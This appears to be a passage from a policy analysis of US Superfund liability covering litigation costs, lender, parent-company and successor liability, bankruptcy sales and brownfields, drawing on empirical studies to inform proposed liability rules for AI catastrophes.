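A refinery pays the same tax on a barrel of oil however carefully it disposes of its waste. The tax can pay for orphan shares, but it gives nobody a reason to take care. Tirole's alternative to extended liability is for the government to tax risky firms directly, and that tax would need to rise and fall with the risk.

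The fund also makes the liability rules work better. Experts told GAO that the EPA lost bargaining power as the fund shrank, because a firm has less reason to settle if it doubts that the agency can afford to clean up the site itself and then bill the firm.

Congress had tried to keep orphan shares small. The 1980 law required businesses that handle hazardous substances to show that they could pay for a clean-up, much as Texas later required oil producers to post bonds. Almost three decades later, GAO reported that the EPA had still not implemented this requirement because of other priorities and a lack of funds, according to the agency.

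### How much went to lawyers and disputes

By the early 1990s critics were complaining that Superfund produced more litigation than clean-up. RAND, a research institute in California, set out to measure the programme's transaction costs, meaning roughly the money spent on deciding who should pay rather than on investigating and cleaning up a site. Most of this money goes to lawyers, and some to negotiators and technical studies that firms commission to contest the EPA's plans.

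*Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992) covers insurers and very large industrial firms. *Private-Sector Cleanup Expenditures and Transaction Costs at 18 Superfund Sites* (Dixon, Drezner and Hammitt, 1993) reports a survey of 108 smaller companies. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Who paid | Sample | Years | Share of spending that went on disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
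| Firms with revenue above $20 billion | 5 firms, 49 sites | 1984–89 | 19% |
| Firms with revenue of $1 billion to $20 billion | part of 108 firms, 18 sites | 1981–91 | 19% |
| Firms with revenue of $100 million to $1 billion | same survey | 1981–91 | 15% |
| Firms with revenue below $100 million | same survey | 1981–91 | 60% |
| All private responsible parties at the 18 sites | estimate from the survey | 1981–91 | 32% |
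| Insurers | 4 insurers | 1986–89 | 88% |

The overall figure of 32% is uncertain. Dixon and colleagues put the range at 20% to 44% and warned that even this might be too narrow, because their data did not fully meet the assumptions behind it. The small firms' 60% is high mainly because they tend to have sent little waste, rather than because of their size as such. Disputing a claim has a fixed cost, so their legal bills are large compared with their share of the clean-up. The insurers' 88% reflects disputes over what old policies covered, and counting only claims the insurers had closed lowers it to 69%.

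Dixon (1994), in *Fixing Superfund*, calculated that disputes took 36%, or about $4 billion, of the $11.3 billion that responsible parties and insurers together had spent by 1991. The share was likely to fall as work progressed, since at the 18 sites disputes took 51% of spending before the first full site study began but 20% once construction was under way. Dixon expected the final share to be 23% to 31%.

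GAO's *Legal Expenses for Cleanup-Related Activities of Major U.S. Corporations* (1994), a separate survey, gave similar results. It covered the 1,000 companies on *Fortune*'s lists of the largest industrial and service corporations. Of the 666 that replied, 367 had been involved at Superfund sites. Their median spending since 1987 was $1 million on clean-up and $500,000 on legal work. Legal work made up 46% of spending at companies that had only been minor contributors, and 28% at those with a major role at three or more sites. About 71% of the companies had sued other private parties or been sued by them. The companies most often cited the work of dividing the bill as the reason their legal costs rose.

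These companies had an interest in making the law look wasteful, and the RAND surveys also relied on firms' own records. But the studies agree fairly well, and they leave out the government's costs. The EPA was then spending about 15% of its $1.5 billion annual Superfund budget on enforcement.

Litigation later declined, from 214 new Superfund cases in federal district courts in 1994 to 111 in 2007, by GAO's count. Almost all of the decline was in suits by businesses and other private plaintiffs, which fell from 142 to 44. The average number of defendants per case fell from 23 to 6. By 2007 the federal government was settling 77% of its cases before filing them, up from 51%. Those cases spent a median of about three months in court, compared with nearly sixteen for the others.

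Part of the decline reflects fewer active sites. The experts GAO interviewed also credited the EPA's settlement reforms and court rulings that had by then answered the main questions about what the statute meant. GAO found no comprehensive data on what the parties were spending, so nobody can say how far RAND's percentages fell.

A new law on AI liability would bring back the uncertainty of Superfund's early years, unless Congress included rules for dividing damages. But an AI case might involve one developer and a handful of large suppliers and investors, and RAND's results suggest that disputes take a smaller part of the money when each party has a large share of the bill. The figure for insurers is less encouraging, because an AI catastrophe would also raise the question of what existing policies cover.

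### What the money bought

Superfund's defenders can point to the roughly $52.5 billion in commitments that the EPA obtained between 1980 and September 2025, according to EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025*. Of this, $44.2 billion was for clean-up and $8.3 billion was to reimburse the agency for work it had done. Fiscal year 2025 contributed $714 million for clean-up and future work and $174 million in reimbursement. Without the liability rules, taxpayers would have had to pay most of this money, or the sites would have stayed contaminated.

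These figures partly count work that firms have only agreed to do, and the EPA estimates its value. The total also leaves out what the parties spent on disputes over who should pay. If Dixon's range of 23% to 31% held for the whole period, they spent another $16 billion to $24 billion on those disputes. This is a rough guess based on data from the programme's first decade, but it suggests that each dollar of clean-up cost private firms and their insurers about $1.30 to $1.45.

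Public funding would have avoided many of the disputes, but Congress would have had to keep voting for the money. The best argument for liability here is that the Superfund taxes lapsed for more than 26 years, while responsible parties remained liable. Anyone who proposes a common fund to cover AI catastrophes has to explain why contributions to it would be less likely to lapse.

The official total also does not include clean-ups that firms carried out on their own to stay out of the programme. Dixon and colleagues list these clean-ups as a possible advantage of the liability approach, along with more careful inspection of land before a sale or loan, and cheaper clean-ups, since the firms that pay have a reason to control costs. They did not measure any of these benefits. The possible drawbacks they list include delay and investors' reluctance to redevelop old industrial land that might be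 contaminated.

### Waste from before 1980

None of these sums is evidence that Superfund made anyone more careful. Much of the liability was for waste that firms had dumped before Congress passed the law. Hooker Chemical stopped dumping at Love Canal in 1953, so a law passed 27 years later could make somebody pay for the damage but could not have changed Hooker's decisions.

Retroactive liability can still have some effect on conduct. The owner of an old dump may repair a leaking tank before the contamination spreads, and firms that have seen Congress impose liability retroactively once may fear that it will do so again. But Dixon and colleagues point out that liability for future disposal would be enough for the usual purpose of encouraging care. Superfund also imposes liability for future disposal, and Healy argues that Congress meant it to set a new standard of care for handling hazardous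 waste.

It is hard to test whether Superfund made firms more careful. Federal rules on handling hazardous waste, issued under a separate 1976 statute, took effect in the same year that Congress passed Superfund. If firms became more careful during the 1980s, either law could be the reason.

A law on AI catastrophes would apply mainly to future decisions by developers and their suppliers, so it could deter harm in a way Superfund could not at its oldest sites, where the pollution predated the law. Evidence on whether extended liability deters must come from narrower legal changes, in which courts or Congress altered who would pay for future pollution.

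## Superfund and lenders

Congress made one such change in 1996, when it narrowed the conditions under which a lender must pay to clean up a borrower's site. For six years before that, lenders with collateral in Alabama, Florida and Georgia had faced a stricter rule than most lenders elsewhere. The economist Aymeric Bellon used this difference to estimate how a lender's liability affects its borrowers' pollution. The interpretation of his results depends partly on what the stricter rule was, which lawyers disputed at the time.

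### An exemption for lenders that stay out of management

In some states a lender holds legal title to mortgaged land until the borrower repays the loan. A law that charges owners for clean-ups could have made banks liable merely for lending. The Department of Justice's *Brief For The United States In Opposition* (1990) quotes the congressman who proposed a remedy as saying that the bill's first definition of an owner had inadvertently included such lenders. His proposal led to the secured creditor exemption of 1980, which covers anyone who holds evidence of ownership mainly to protect a claim on collateral, without "participating in the management" of the site.

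Congress did not define participation or say what happens when a borrower defaults and the lender forecloses (takes or sells the collateral to recover the debt). Burcat, Shorey and colleagues (1991) point out in *The Law of Environmental Lender Liability* that the exemption, by protecting only some creditors, ironically suggested to courts that the others could be liable.

The first important case was *United States v. Mirabile* (1985), over a former paint factory. Three lenders to the factory's previous owner asked a federal court in Pennsylvania to release them from the suit. The court held that a lender loses the exemption only if it takes part in the site's day-to-day operations. It released a bank that had foreclosed after the factory closed, boarded up the windows, changed the locks, asked what it would cost to dispose of some drums, and passed the property on within four months. It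 also released a federal lending agency that had a contractual right to help manage the company but never used it. It kept the third lender in the case because of testimony that one of its loan officers had often visited the factory and insisted on changes to manufacturing and staffing. The judge accepted that making lenders liable might lead to more responsible management of such sites, but left that decision to Congress.

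In *United States v. Maryland Bank & Trust* (1986), the bank had bought the contaminated site at its own foreclosure sale and owned it for nearly four years. The EPA cleaned up the site after the bank refused to. The court held that the exemption did not apply because by then the bank was protecting an investment rather than a loan, but it left open what would happen to a bank that resold promptly. Another Pennsylvania court was stricter in *Guidice v. BFG Electroplating* (1989), where a bank had resold the land after eight months. It held that the exemption protected the bank before it bought the land but not while it was the owner. A bank whose borrower had defaulted therefore had to ask whether a contaminated site was worth more than the clean-up would cost. If it was not, the safest course was to avoid taking ownership.

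### What the Eleventh Circuit decided in 1990

Fleet Factors, a finance company, advanced money to Swainsboro Print Works, a cloth printer in Georgia, against its customers' unpaid bills and took the factory, equipment and stock as collateral. The printer filed for bankruptcy protection in 1979 and stopped work in 1981. Fleet then hired an auctioneer to sell the equipment and a second contractor to remove what did not sell. The EPA later spent about $375,000 to remove some 700 rusty drums of dyes and chemicals, vats of sodium cyanide, and 44 truckloads of asbestos. The government alleged that the auctioneer had moved drums of chemicals and that people taking out machinery had knocked asbestos off the pipes.

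The trial judge applied the *Mirabile* test. He found that nothing Fleet did before the auction made it liable, but that a trial was needed on what its contractors did afterwards. Fleet appealed. In May 1990 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, agreed that there should be a trial but rejected the *Mirabile* test. It held that a lender could lose the exemption without taking part in daily operations or in any decision about waste, if its involvement in management was so broad that it "could affect hazardous waste disposal decisions if it so chose".

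Banks and many lawyers took this to mean that a mere capacity to influence a borrower's handling of waste made a lender liable. John Fogarty, an EPA lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in *The Legal Case Against Lender Liability* (1991) that this reading dropped half the test. A lender had to take some actual part in managing the borrower before its capacity to influence waste mattered. The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court the same thing. The opinion supports them, since it lets lenders monitor any aspect of a borrower's business. Fleet's alleged involvement also went well beyond monitoring. According to the government, Fleet approved shipments, set the price of surplus stock, decided when to lay off workers and controlled access to the site.

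A few months later, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Bergsoe Metal* that a port authority which had helped finance a lead recycling plant was exempt. The port had a right to inspect the plant and take it back, but the court looked at what the port had done and found that it had not managed the plant.

The two rulings are compatible in theory, but banks in the Eleventh Circuit still had good reason to worry. Loan contracts usually give the bank a say in a borrower's larger decisions, and the bank uses those rights most when the borrower is in trouble. Burcat and colleagues concluded that a lender could not exercise most of its rights over a loan in default without risking liability under the Eleventh Circuit's test. In January 1991, the Supreme Court declined to hear Fleet's case.

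### The EPA's rule and the Act of 1996

In April 1992 the EPA issued a rule that largely restored the banks' earlier understanding of the exemption. *EPA Issues Long-Awaited Lender Liability Rule* (Quentel, 1992) describes its terms. Having power over a borrower without using it did not count as participation. A lender could inspect a site, require the borrower to clean it up, and renegotiate a troubled loan. It could also foreclose, provided it put the property up for sale within twelve months and did not reject a fair offer after six months.

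States and chemical manufacturers' associations immediately challenged the rule, since other responsible parties pay more when a bank pays nothing. In *Kelley v. EPA* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down, holding that Congress had left the courts, not the agency, to interpret who was liable. The EPA kept using the rule to decide whom to sue, but this gave lenders little protection because other responsible parties could still sue them and the EPA could change its policy.

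Congress then put most of the rule into the statute. President Clinton signed the Asset Conservation, Lender Liability, and Deposit Insurance Protection Act on 30 September 1996 as a small part of a spending law several thousand pages long. *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries* (Buzbee 1996) reports that the text came from the banking committees, that Congress held no public hearings on it, and that no major national newspaper had reported that it might pass.

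Under the Act, a lender participates in management only if it actually takes part in running the site. The Act expressly excludes lenders that merely have the capacity to influence management. While the borrower still holds the site, the lender can lose its exemption by taking over decisions about environmental compliance, so that it becomes responsible for how the site handles hazardous waste, or by controlling daily operations as a manager would. The lender keeps its exemption if it inspects the site, puts environmental conditions in the loan contract, or demands that the borrower deal with a leak. It can also foreclose without losing the exemption if it tries to sell the property as soon as it reasonably can.

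### What banks said about the stricter rule

A lender ordinarily risks only the money it has lent, but under Superfund it could lose far more. Suppose a bank lends $1 million against a factory whose site would cost $30 million to clean up, roughly the average for a Superfund site in the mid-1990s. If the bank charged two extra percentage points of interest for this risk, it would collect an extra $20,000 a year, and would need 1,500 such loans to pay for one clean-up a year. A bank that could not tell which borrowers had contaminated sites might well have stopped lending to whole industries.

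Much of the evidence that banks reacted comes from banks and their lawyers. Burcat and colleagues quote an American Bankers Association estimate that 75% of banks had changed how they lent to businesses such as petrol stations because of possible environmental hazards. The figure does not distinguish banks that refused such loans from banks that only added a form to the application. Burcat and colleagues, who were practising lawyers, add that in many industries a borrower could hardly get a loan without paying for an environmental audit and accepting many conditions.

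Buzbee thought this scrutiny had discouraged pollution in a way the EPA's own staff never could have. But he also thought the Eleventh Circuit's decision might have led some lenders to avoid risky collateral altogether, and others to stop supervising borrowers for fear that a court would treat supervision as management.

The industry's court filings went much further. One brief urging the Supreme Court to take Fleet's case, quoted on the legal website Mondaq, predicted more bankruptcies because lenders would seldom find it worth risking a clean-up bill to rescue a struggling borrower. Other briefs said the decision had "wreaked havoc" on commercial practice. The Department of Justice answered that they offered no evidence of this. It added that the government had rarely pursued lenders, and generally only when they were deeply involved in running the site.

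Credit was tight in 1990 and 1991, but hundreds of banks and savings institutions were also failing, and regulators were pressing the survivors to take fewer risks. Fogarty thought these troubles explained much of the lenders' alarm. He also conceded that it hardly mattered whether the threat was real, since banks would keep limiting credit to risky businesses as long as they believed in it. The filings and surveys of the period are not enough to separate the two causes, which would require comparing borrowers whose lenders faced the stricter rule with similar borrowers whose lenders did not.

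### Bellon's comparison of plants inside and outside the Eleventh Circuit

Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, treats the 1996 Act as a natural experiment. Before the Act, lenders to factories in the Eleventh Circuit were more exposed to clean-up costs than lenders elsewhere. Afterwards, the same statute covered them all. Bellon used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in pollution at plants elsewhere from the change at Eleventh Circuit plants over the same years. If pollution would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the difference is the effect of relieving lenders of liability.

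He matched the EPA's inventory of toxic releases to confidential Census Bureau records on each plant's output, costs and workforce. The sample covers about 3,400 plants belonging to 1,200 firms from 1992 to 1999, including 250 plants in the Eleventh Circuit. He followed each chemical at each plant separately and removed trends common to a chemical or an industry.

On-site pollution of the kind Superfund covers rose by about 13% at Eleventh Circuit plants relative to the others. The chance that a plant released a given chemical on site at all rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 12%. Plants also became less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution. Air emissions, which do not expose an owner to Superfund liability in the same way, hardly changed. This is evidence against a general boom in the region's factories as the explanation, because a boom would have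 increased both kinds of pollution.

In February 2026, the Census Bureau published *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, a new version of the study. It reaches the same conclusion about pollution but reports a much smaller fall in abatement (the work firms do to cut pollution). It also adds evidence about loans.

| Outcome | 2021 draft | 2026 working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution, when lenders' liability fell | up about 13% | up |
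| Abatement, when lenders' liability fell | process changes 37% less common | investment down 14.7% |
| Production, when lenders' liability fell | no significant change | small effect |
| Employment, when lenders' liability fell | up about 2% | small effect |
| Loan terms, where lenders' liability was higher | not measured | less favourable pricing, shorter maturities |

The two abatement figures may measure different things. The 2021 figure is based on whether a plant reported any change to its production process, whereas the 2026 figure describes investment in abatement technology. The newer, smaller figure is safer to use. The draft's abstract also reports a 17.5% increase in environmental violations, but its results section gives 21% for violations and 17.5% for on-site chemical releases. The violations result is the least reliable of the results because it changes sign if the analysis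 leaves out trends over time.

The loan terms help explain what lenders were doing. In 2021 Bellon had no good data on firms' borrowing, so he inferred the lenders' role from which plants changed most. Pollution rose more at firms with heavy debts, at firms closer to bankruptcy, and for chemicals that cause cancer, where a liable lender would have had the most reason to monitor the borrower. The 2026 paper finds that lenders facing more liability charged more and lent for shorter periods. Higher charges give a borrower a financial reason to become cleaner if the price depends on its conduct. A bank that must decide every two years whether to renew a loan can inspect the site each time and threaten to stop lending, although the paper says only that lenders may have used short loans this way.

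### How far to trust the estimate

The finding that pollution increased is more reliable than the estimated size of the increase. In most cases a plant released none of a given chemical on site, so Bellon had to add one to every figure before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, the resulting percentage depends partly on the unit of measurement. He also found an increase using other measures and with every combination of controls he tried.

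All the treated plants are in three neighbouring states, so anything else that changed there in 1996 and affected land and water pollution, but not air pollution or output, would look like an effect of the Act. Bellon checked twelve measures of the states' taxes, economies and public finances and found no sign of a separate shock. Calculated margins of error also tend to be too small when only one region is treated, though his results held up under several ways of calculating them.

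The EPA's rule raises a further doubt because it also applied in the Eleventh Circuit, from 1992 until the court annulled it in 1994. If lenders' exposure to liability affects how much borrowers pollute, plants there should have become somewhat cleaner after that, yet Bellon finds no difference in trend between the two groups before 1995. Lenders may never have relied on the rule, which was under challenge from the start, or they may have responded less closely to the law than the main result implies.

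Even so, this is much better evidence than the court filings, and it goes against Pitchford's prediction that lender liability can backfire. It does not refute his model, which covers rare accidents and precautions that lenders can't see, because Bellon measured routine releases, which a lender can learn about from public reports.

### Whether lenders stopped looking or stopped lending

If getting involved makes a lender liable, it has a reason to stay away. A bank that sends in an engineer and tells the borrower how to store its drums may have begun to manage the site, but a bank that never visits is safe. If merely having the capacity to get involved creates liability, staying away does not help, and the lender's only sure protection is to refuse the loan. Similarly, a cloud host that would be liable only for models it had inspected would have a reason not to inspect them. If it would be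 liable for any model it could have switched off, its only sure protection would be to refuse to host the model.

Judges disagreed about whether a low threshold for liability would make lenders monitor borrowers more or less. The *Guidice* court wanted a high threshold, so that banks would feel free to monitor their borrowers. It expected a low one to make them drop troubled companies and call in their loans. The Eleventh Circuit expected a low threshold to make banks examine a borrower's waste systems before lending, charge more where those systems were poor, and insist on improvements. It added that a lender already involved enough to lose the exemption would want to fix the hazard instead of "studiously avoiding" it. That may be true, but a lender that still has the exemption has a strong reason to avoid becoming that involved.

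Bellon's results fit the Eleventh Circuit's forecast better. Where lenders faced the stricter rule, they charged more and borrowers polluted less. If lenders had also refused many loans, production should have recovered once the Act removed the threat of liability, but it hardly changed. If lost business had caused the fall in pollution, air emissions would have fallen too.

However, Bellon's sample is poorly suited to detecting refused loans. The average plant had 591 workers, and firms of that size can usually find another lender or issue bonds. The American Bankers Association was talking about petrol stations, and small businesses with old tanks and only one local bank could have lost their credit without affecting Bellon's figures. The industry's claim therefore remains untested for the borrowers most likely to have been refused.

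The evidence that lenders inspected less after 1996 is indirect. Under the Act, inspecting no longer exposed a lender to liability, but a lender that didn't inspect now risked only its loan and the value of its collateral. Buzbee predicted that banks would investigate less, particularly when a loan was short-term, the borrower had plenty of other assets, or the return was high. Nobody has counted the inspections, but the rise in pollution and the fall in abatement are what one would expect if he was right.

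Research on other kinds of lending suggests that higher interest rates alone are not enough to reduce pollution. Ongena, Qui and colleagues (2026), in *Priced Only When It Hurts*, found that US banks largely ignored pollution risk in their loan prices until regulators began testing whether the banks had enough capital to survive a crisis. The banks then raised polluting borrowers' interest rates by as much as a one- or two-step credit downgrade would have, but emissions did not fall. Kacperczyk and Peydró (2026), in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, found that banks with climate commitments lent less to companies with high carbon emissions. Those companies shrank and invested less, but their future emissions did not fall either.

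Neither group of banks would have had to pay for the pollution. A liable lender gains directly when its borrower pollutes less, so it has more reason to write conditions into a loan and check that the borrower meets them. *Spillover Effects of Environmental Enforcement Actions through Private Lending* (Dai, Landsman and Peng, 2024) comes closer to this case, finding that when regulators took action against one of a lender's borrowers, the lender's other borrowers cut their toxic releases. This suggests that lenders can influence borrowers once they have a reason to.

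The 1996 Act stopped penalising lenders for inspecting their borrowers, but gave them no new reason to do so. A rule could try to remove the penalty and also encourage inspection by making lenders liable whether or not they took part in a borrower's management, and reducing the share of liability for those that had inspected properly. Bellon's study cannot show how many lenders would have kept lending under such a rule, because even in the Eleventh Circuit they could protect themselves by staying out of management.

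## Superfund and parent companies, successors and buyers of land

A bank can avoid Superfund liability by staying out of its borrower's management, but this is harder for a parent company, which chooses its subsidiary's directors and approves its budget. Firms that had no connection with a site during the pollution can also be liable if they later took over the polluter's business or bought its land.

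The history of a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, involves a parent company, a successor and a buyer of land. In 1965 the food company CPC International set up a subsidiary to buy the business of the Ott Chemical Company, and the subsidiary went on polluting the site. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972 to a company that went bankrupt in 1977, and state officials found thousands of leaking drums on the land. A subsidiary of the aerospace company Aerojet-General then bought the site from the bankruptcy trustee. The EPA's clean-up plan would cost tens of millions of dollars, and in 1989 the government sued to recover its costs.

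### When a parent is liable

The U.S. Supreme Court used the case, *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), to settle when a parent company must pay. Bestfoods was CPC's later name.

A parent that merely owns a polluting subsidiary is liable only if a court "pierces the corporate veil", or disregards the legal separation between a company and its shareholders. Courts do this when shareholders have abused the separation, for example by using the company to commit fraud. The Court held that Superfund had not widened this old exception to limited liability.

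A parent is also liable if it operated the polluting plant itself. It must have managed or directed work related to pollution, such as disposing of waste or deciding how to comply with environmental rules. It might do this by running the plant in a joint venture with the subsidiary, or by sending one of its own employees to run it. Many executives hold posts at both companies, and courts presume that they act for the subsidiary when they deal with its plant (Cannon and Michaels, 2003, *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript*). According to the law firm Reed Smith (1998), the Court considered the critical question to be whether the parent's actions at the plant were "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight". Monitoring a subsidiary, approving its budget and setting general policies are normal.

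CPC's environmental affairs director held no post at the subsidiary but had dealt with the Ott plant's waste problems and its regulators. The Supreme Court thought this might make CPC an operator and sent the case back. The trial court decided that the director's work was ordinary oversight and that CPC was not liable.

Like the rule for lenders, this rule gives a parent a reason to stay out of its subsidiary's operations. But a parent can do far more harm than a lender without getting involved in them. For example, it can refuse to pay for new storage tanks, which counts as normal budgeting, and leave the subsidiary to face the consequences.

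### What happened at the plants

Before 1998 the federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was liable under Superfund for its subsidiary's pollution. Three circuits held the parent liable if it was able to control the subsidiary, and four if it actually exercised control. The rest required a court to pierce the corporate veil, which means disregarding the subsidiary's separate legal identity. The Supreme Court replaced all of these tests in *Bestfoods*, so parents whose subsidiaries had plants in the seven circuits that used a control test became much better protected.

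Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this split for a difference-in-differences study. They used reports to the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. About half the plants were in the seven affected circuits. Some parents had plants both inside and outside those circuits, so Akey and Appel could compare plants with the same parent in the same year. They could also control for trends shared by plants releasing the same chemical.

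Toxic releases to the ground rose by 5–9% at the affected plants, relative to the others, over the five years after the ruling. The increase was about as large for chemicals known to harm people as for the rest. In the main estimates, the affected plants cut back by 15–17% on process changes that reduce pollution, but not on cheaper measures such as better record keeping. Neither output nor employment changed noticeably, so the extra pollution came from taking less care rather than from making more goods.

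A parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay, so Shavell's theory predicts the largest effect at financially weak subsidiaries. The table gives estimated changes in ground pollution for several groups, on a logarithmic scale where 0.05 means an increase of about 5%.

| Plants compared | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| With a parent company / without one | 0.047 to 0.086 | −0.018 to −0.006 |
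| Slow to pay their suppliers / prompt | about 0.09 | slightly negative |
| Listed parent already paying for a clean-up / not paying for one | 0.249 | 0.057 |
| Listed parent closer to financial distress / further from it | 0.378 | 0.125 |

If a regional boom or a change in local attitudes had caused the increase, plants without a parent should have polluted more too, but they did not (first row). Air and water pollution, which Superfund enforcement mostly did not address, showed no clear change either. The last three rows fit the theory well, but Akey and Appel warn that affected and unaffected plants within these smaller groups differed in other ways.

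Subsidiaries also became financially weaker. The share with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Parents may have left less money in their subsidiaries once a subsidiary's insolvency could cost them less, or the scores may reflect market awareness of the growing clean-up risk. The study found no reliable increase in closures.

Investors seem to have valued the protection. In the days after the Supreme Court heard arguments, shares in parent companies with many affected plants gained roughly 0.8% to 1.5% more than shares in other parents. Share prices did not react when the Court announced its decision. Akey and Appel think investors had already guessed the result from the justices' questions. That is plausible for a unanimous ruling, but the share-price evidence is still weaker than the pollution evidence.

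Part of the 5–9% gap may come from plants in the comparison circuits becoming a little cleaner. *Bestfoods* increased their parent companies' exposure, because a court there could now hold the parents liable as operators without piercing the veil. Like Bellon's figures for lenders, the percentages are also rough because many entries are zeros, nearly 85% in this case. The increase did appear among plants that were already polluting the ground in 1997, however, and it remained when any one circuit was excluded.

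That last test matters because the two studies overlap in the Eleventh Circuit. Congress relieved lenders of liability there in 1996, and it was one of the seven circuits where parent companies gained protection in 1998. Akey and Appel's result does not depend on that circuit. Bellon's sample runs to 1999, so *Bestfoods* could account for some of the rise he measured in his final year, but not for the earlier rise.

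Bellon's later paper, *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* (2025), looks at private equity firms, another kind of controlling owner. It finds that companies bought by these firms went on to pollute less if their potential liability for pollution was high, and more if it was low. Active owners seem to push a company to do whatever is more profitable, which is a good reason to think that their liability matters.

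An increase of 5–9% is modest, but so was the change in the law, since the subsidiaries themselves remained liable and federal rules on handling waste still applied. Akey and Appel did not compare the damage from the extra pollution with the money saved on abatement, so we cannot tell from their study whether the earlier, stricter rules were worth their cost.

### Firms that take over a polluter's business

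A company that merges with a polluter takes on its liabilities. If a buyer acquires the polluter's shares instead, the liabilities stay with the polluter and reduce the value of those shares. But a buyer can also purchase only the factory, the customer lists and the brand, and leave the old company with the money from the sale and all its liabilities. Under the ordinary rule, such a buyer owes nothing for what the seller did.

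Under the law of successor liability, courts make four exceptions. The buyer is liable if it agreed to take on the seller's debts, or if the purpose of the sale was to defraud creditors. It is also liable if the sale was really a merger, as when the seller's shareholders receive shares in the buyer and the seller dissolves, or if the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, with the same owners and directors under a new name.

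All four leave an easy way to avoid liability. Suppose a business is worth $50 million and has caused $30 million of contamination that nobody has discovered. An unrelated buyer pays $50 million in cash for the assets, the seller's shareholders take the money, and the seller dissolves. When the contamination is discovered, there may be no one left to pay for it. If liability followed the business, a buyer who investigated properly would pay only $20 million, so the people who profited from the pollution would bear its cost.

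Some courts therefore added a fifth exception for Superfund cases, called substantial continuity. The Fourth Circuit applied it in 1992 to a company that had taken over a transformer repair business in North Carolina. Under this test a court asks whether the buyer kept the same employees, managers, premises, products and name, and whether it presented itself to customers as the same business. The old and new companies do not need to have the same owners.

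Courts have since moved away from the test. In *Bestfoods* the Supreme Court said that Superfund had not changed ordinary company law, and several appeals courts concluded that this ruled out a special rule on successors. One of them, the federal appeals court in New York, abandoned the test in 2003 in a case about a company that had bought a uniform-rental business years after the business sent waste to a Long Island landfill. The Ninth Circuit had already refused to adopt the test in the 1990s, when the railways at Arvin, California, tried to make the firm that had bought Brown & Bryant's assets share their clean-up costs. If the railways had won, a solvent company might have had to pay the insolvent distributor's share.

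Product liability law in some states goes further. In 1977 California's Supreme Court held a company liable for an injury from a ladder that its predecessor had made, because the company had bought the business and continued to sell the same line of ladders. The injured man could no longer collect from the old company, and the new one was benefiting from its reputation. (A similar question would arise if an AI developer sold its models and then dissolved.)

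The case against these broader tests is that they discourage useful sales. A buyer that cannot tell how much contamination it might inherit will offer too little or stay away, so a factory may close when a better owner could have kept it open. The narrower exceptions at least let a buyer know in advance which debts it is taking on.

### What a bankruptcy sale can extinguish

A bankrupt company can often give a buyer more protection than a solvent one. Section 363 of the US bankruptcy code lets it sell property "free and clear" of other people's interests if the sale meets at least one of five conditions listed by the American Bankruptcy Institute. For example, the holder of the interest consents, or the price exceeds the total value of the liens on the property. Courts have also allowed such sales to cut off successor liability, though the American Bankruptcy Institute (2015) notes that this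 is controversial.

Its example is the sale of General Motors in 2009, when a new company bought the carmaker's best assets and the bankruptcy court barred most claims over the old company's conduct. Five years later the new company recalled millions of cars because of faulty ignition switches, which some employees had known about before the bankruptcy. In 2016 an appeals court allowed owners of those cars to sue the new company because they had not received proper notice of the sale. Giving notice is very difficult when a harm takes years to appear, since nobody can write to people who do not yet know they are victims.

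The buyer of contaminated land is still liable as its present owner, so buyers leave the worst sites out of the purchase. Many of General Motors' worst sites went to a trust, which received about $773 million to clean them up and find new users for them.

Bankruptcy can also wipe out a surviving company's own debts, including what it owes the EPA for past clean-ups, but it may not wipe out an obligation to clean up a site. In 2008 a federal court ordered Apex Oil to deal with contamination beneath Hartford, Illinois, from a refinery that a corporate predecessor had run. Apex had been through bankruptcy some twenty years earlier and no longer refined oil. The court held that the obligation had survived because the federal waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), entitled the government to a clean-up order but not to money instead. An appeals court agreed.

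After the ruling, creditors of polluting companies had to expect that a clean-up would use up money they might otherwise have collected. According to *Environmental Liabilities Creditors Corporate Pollution* (2022), a research summary from the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research, heavy emitters of chemicals covered by RCRA then released less of them. The fall was larger at firms closer to bankruptcy, and releases of other chemicals did not change. Bonds issued by heavy polluters also lost value, but only where default was likely.

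This is the reverse of the results for parents and lenders, since here protection shrank and pollution fell. It also means that bankruptcy rules can greatly weaken a liability law whose drafters never considered them.

### Buyers of contaminated land

In 1986 Congress created an innocent-landowner defence for current owners of contaminated sites. It protects a buyer who made "all appropriate inquiry" before the purchase without learning of any contamination, and who took due care after discovering it.

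The defence did little for buyers who wanted to redevelop old industrial land. It excluded buyers who investigated carelessly, as well as those who investigated well and found contamination, because they then knew about it. Courts rarely accepted the defence. The EPA could promise not to sue a particular buyer, but it did so case by case and only where it expected a substantial benefit.

Critics of Superfund say it led to brownfields, idle or underused sites that people avoid because they might be contaminated. Developers built on clean land outside the cities instead. *Brownfields Remediated?* (Strickland 2005) cites an estimate of between 450,000 and one million brownfields in the United States.

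Congress responded with the Brownfields Act, which took effect in January 2002. Someone who knowingly buys contaminated land can now avoid liability as its owner. All the dumping must have happened before the purchase, and the buyer must have investigated the site's history. After the purchase, the buyer must cooperate with the clean-up and take reasonable steps to stop any leak. The exemption does not cover buyers affiliated with a party that is already liable, such as a polluter's subsidiary.

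The government can still claim part of what the buyer gains. If it spends $3 million cleaning a site and the cleanup raises the land's value by $2 million, it can place a lien on the land for up to $2 million, payable out of the property. Strickland feared that this lien, together with vague standards for the investigation and reasonable steps, would deter buyers. But it is hard to see why taxpayers should give a developer the increase for nothing.

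### Whether the price of land can solve the problem

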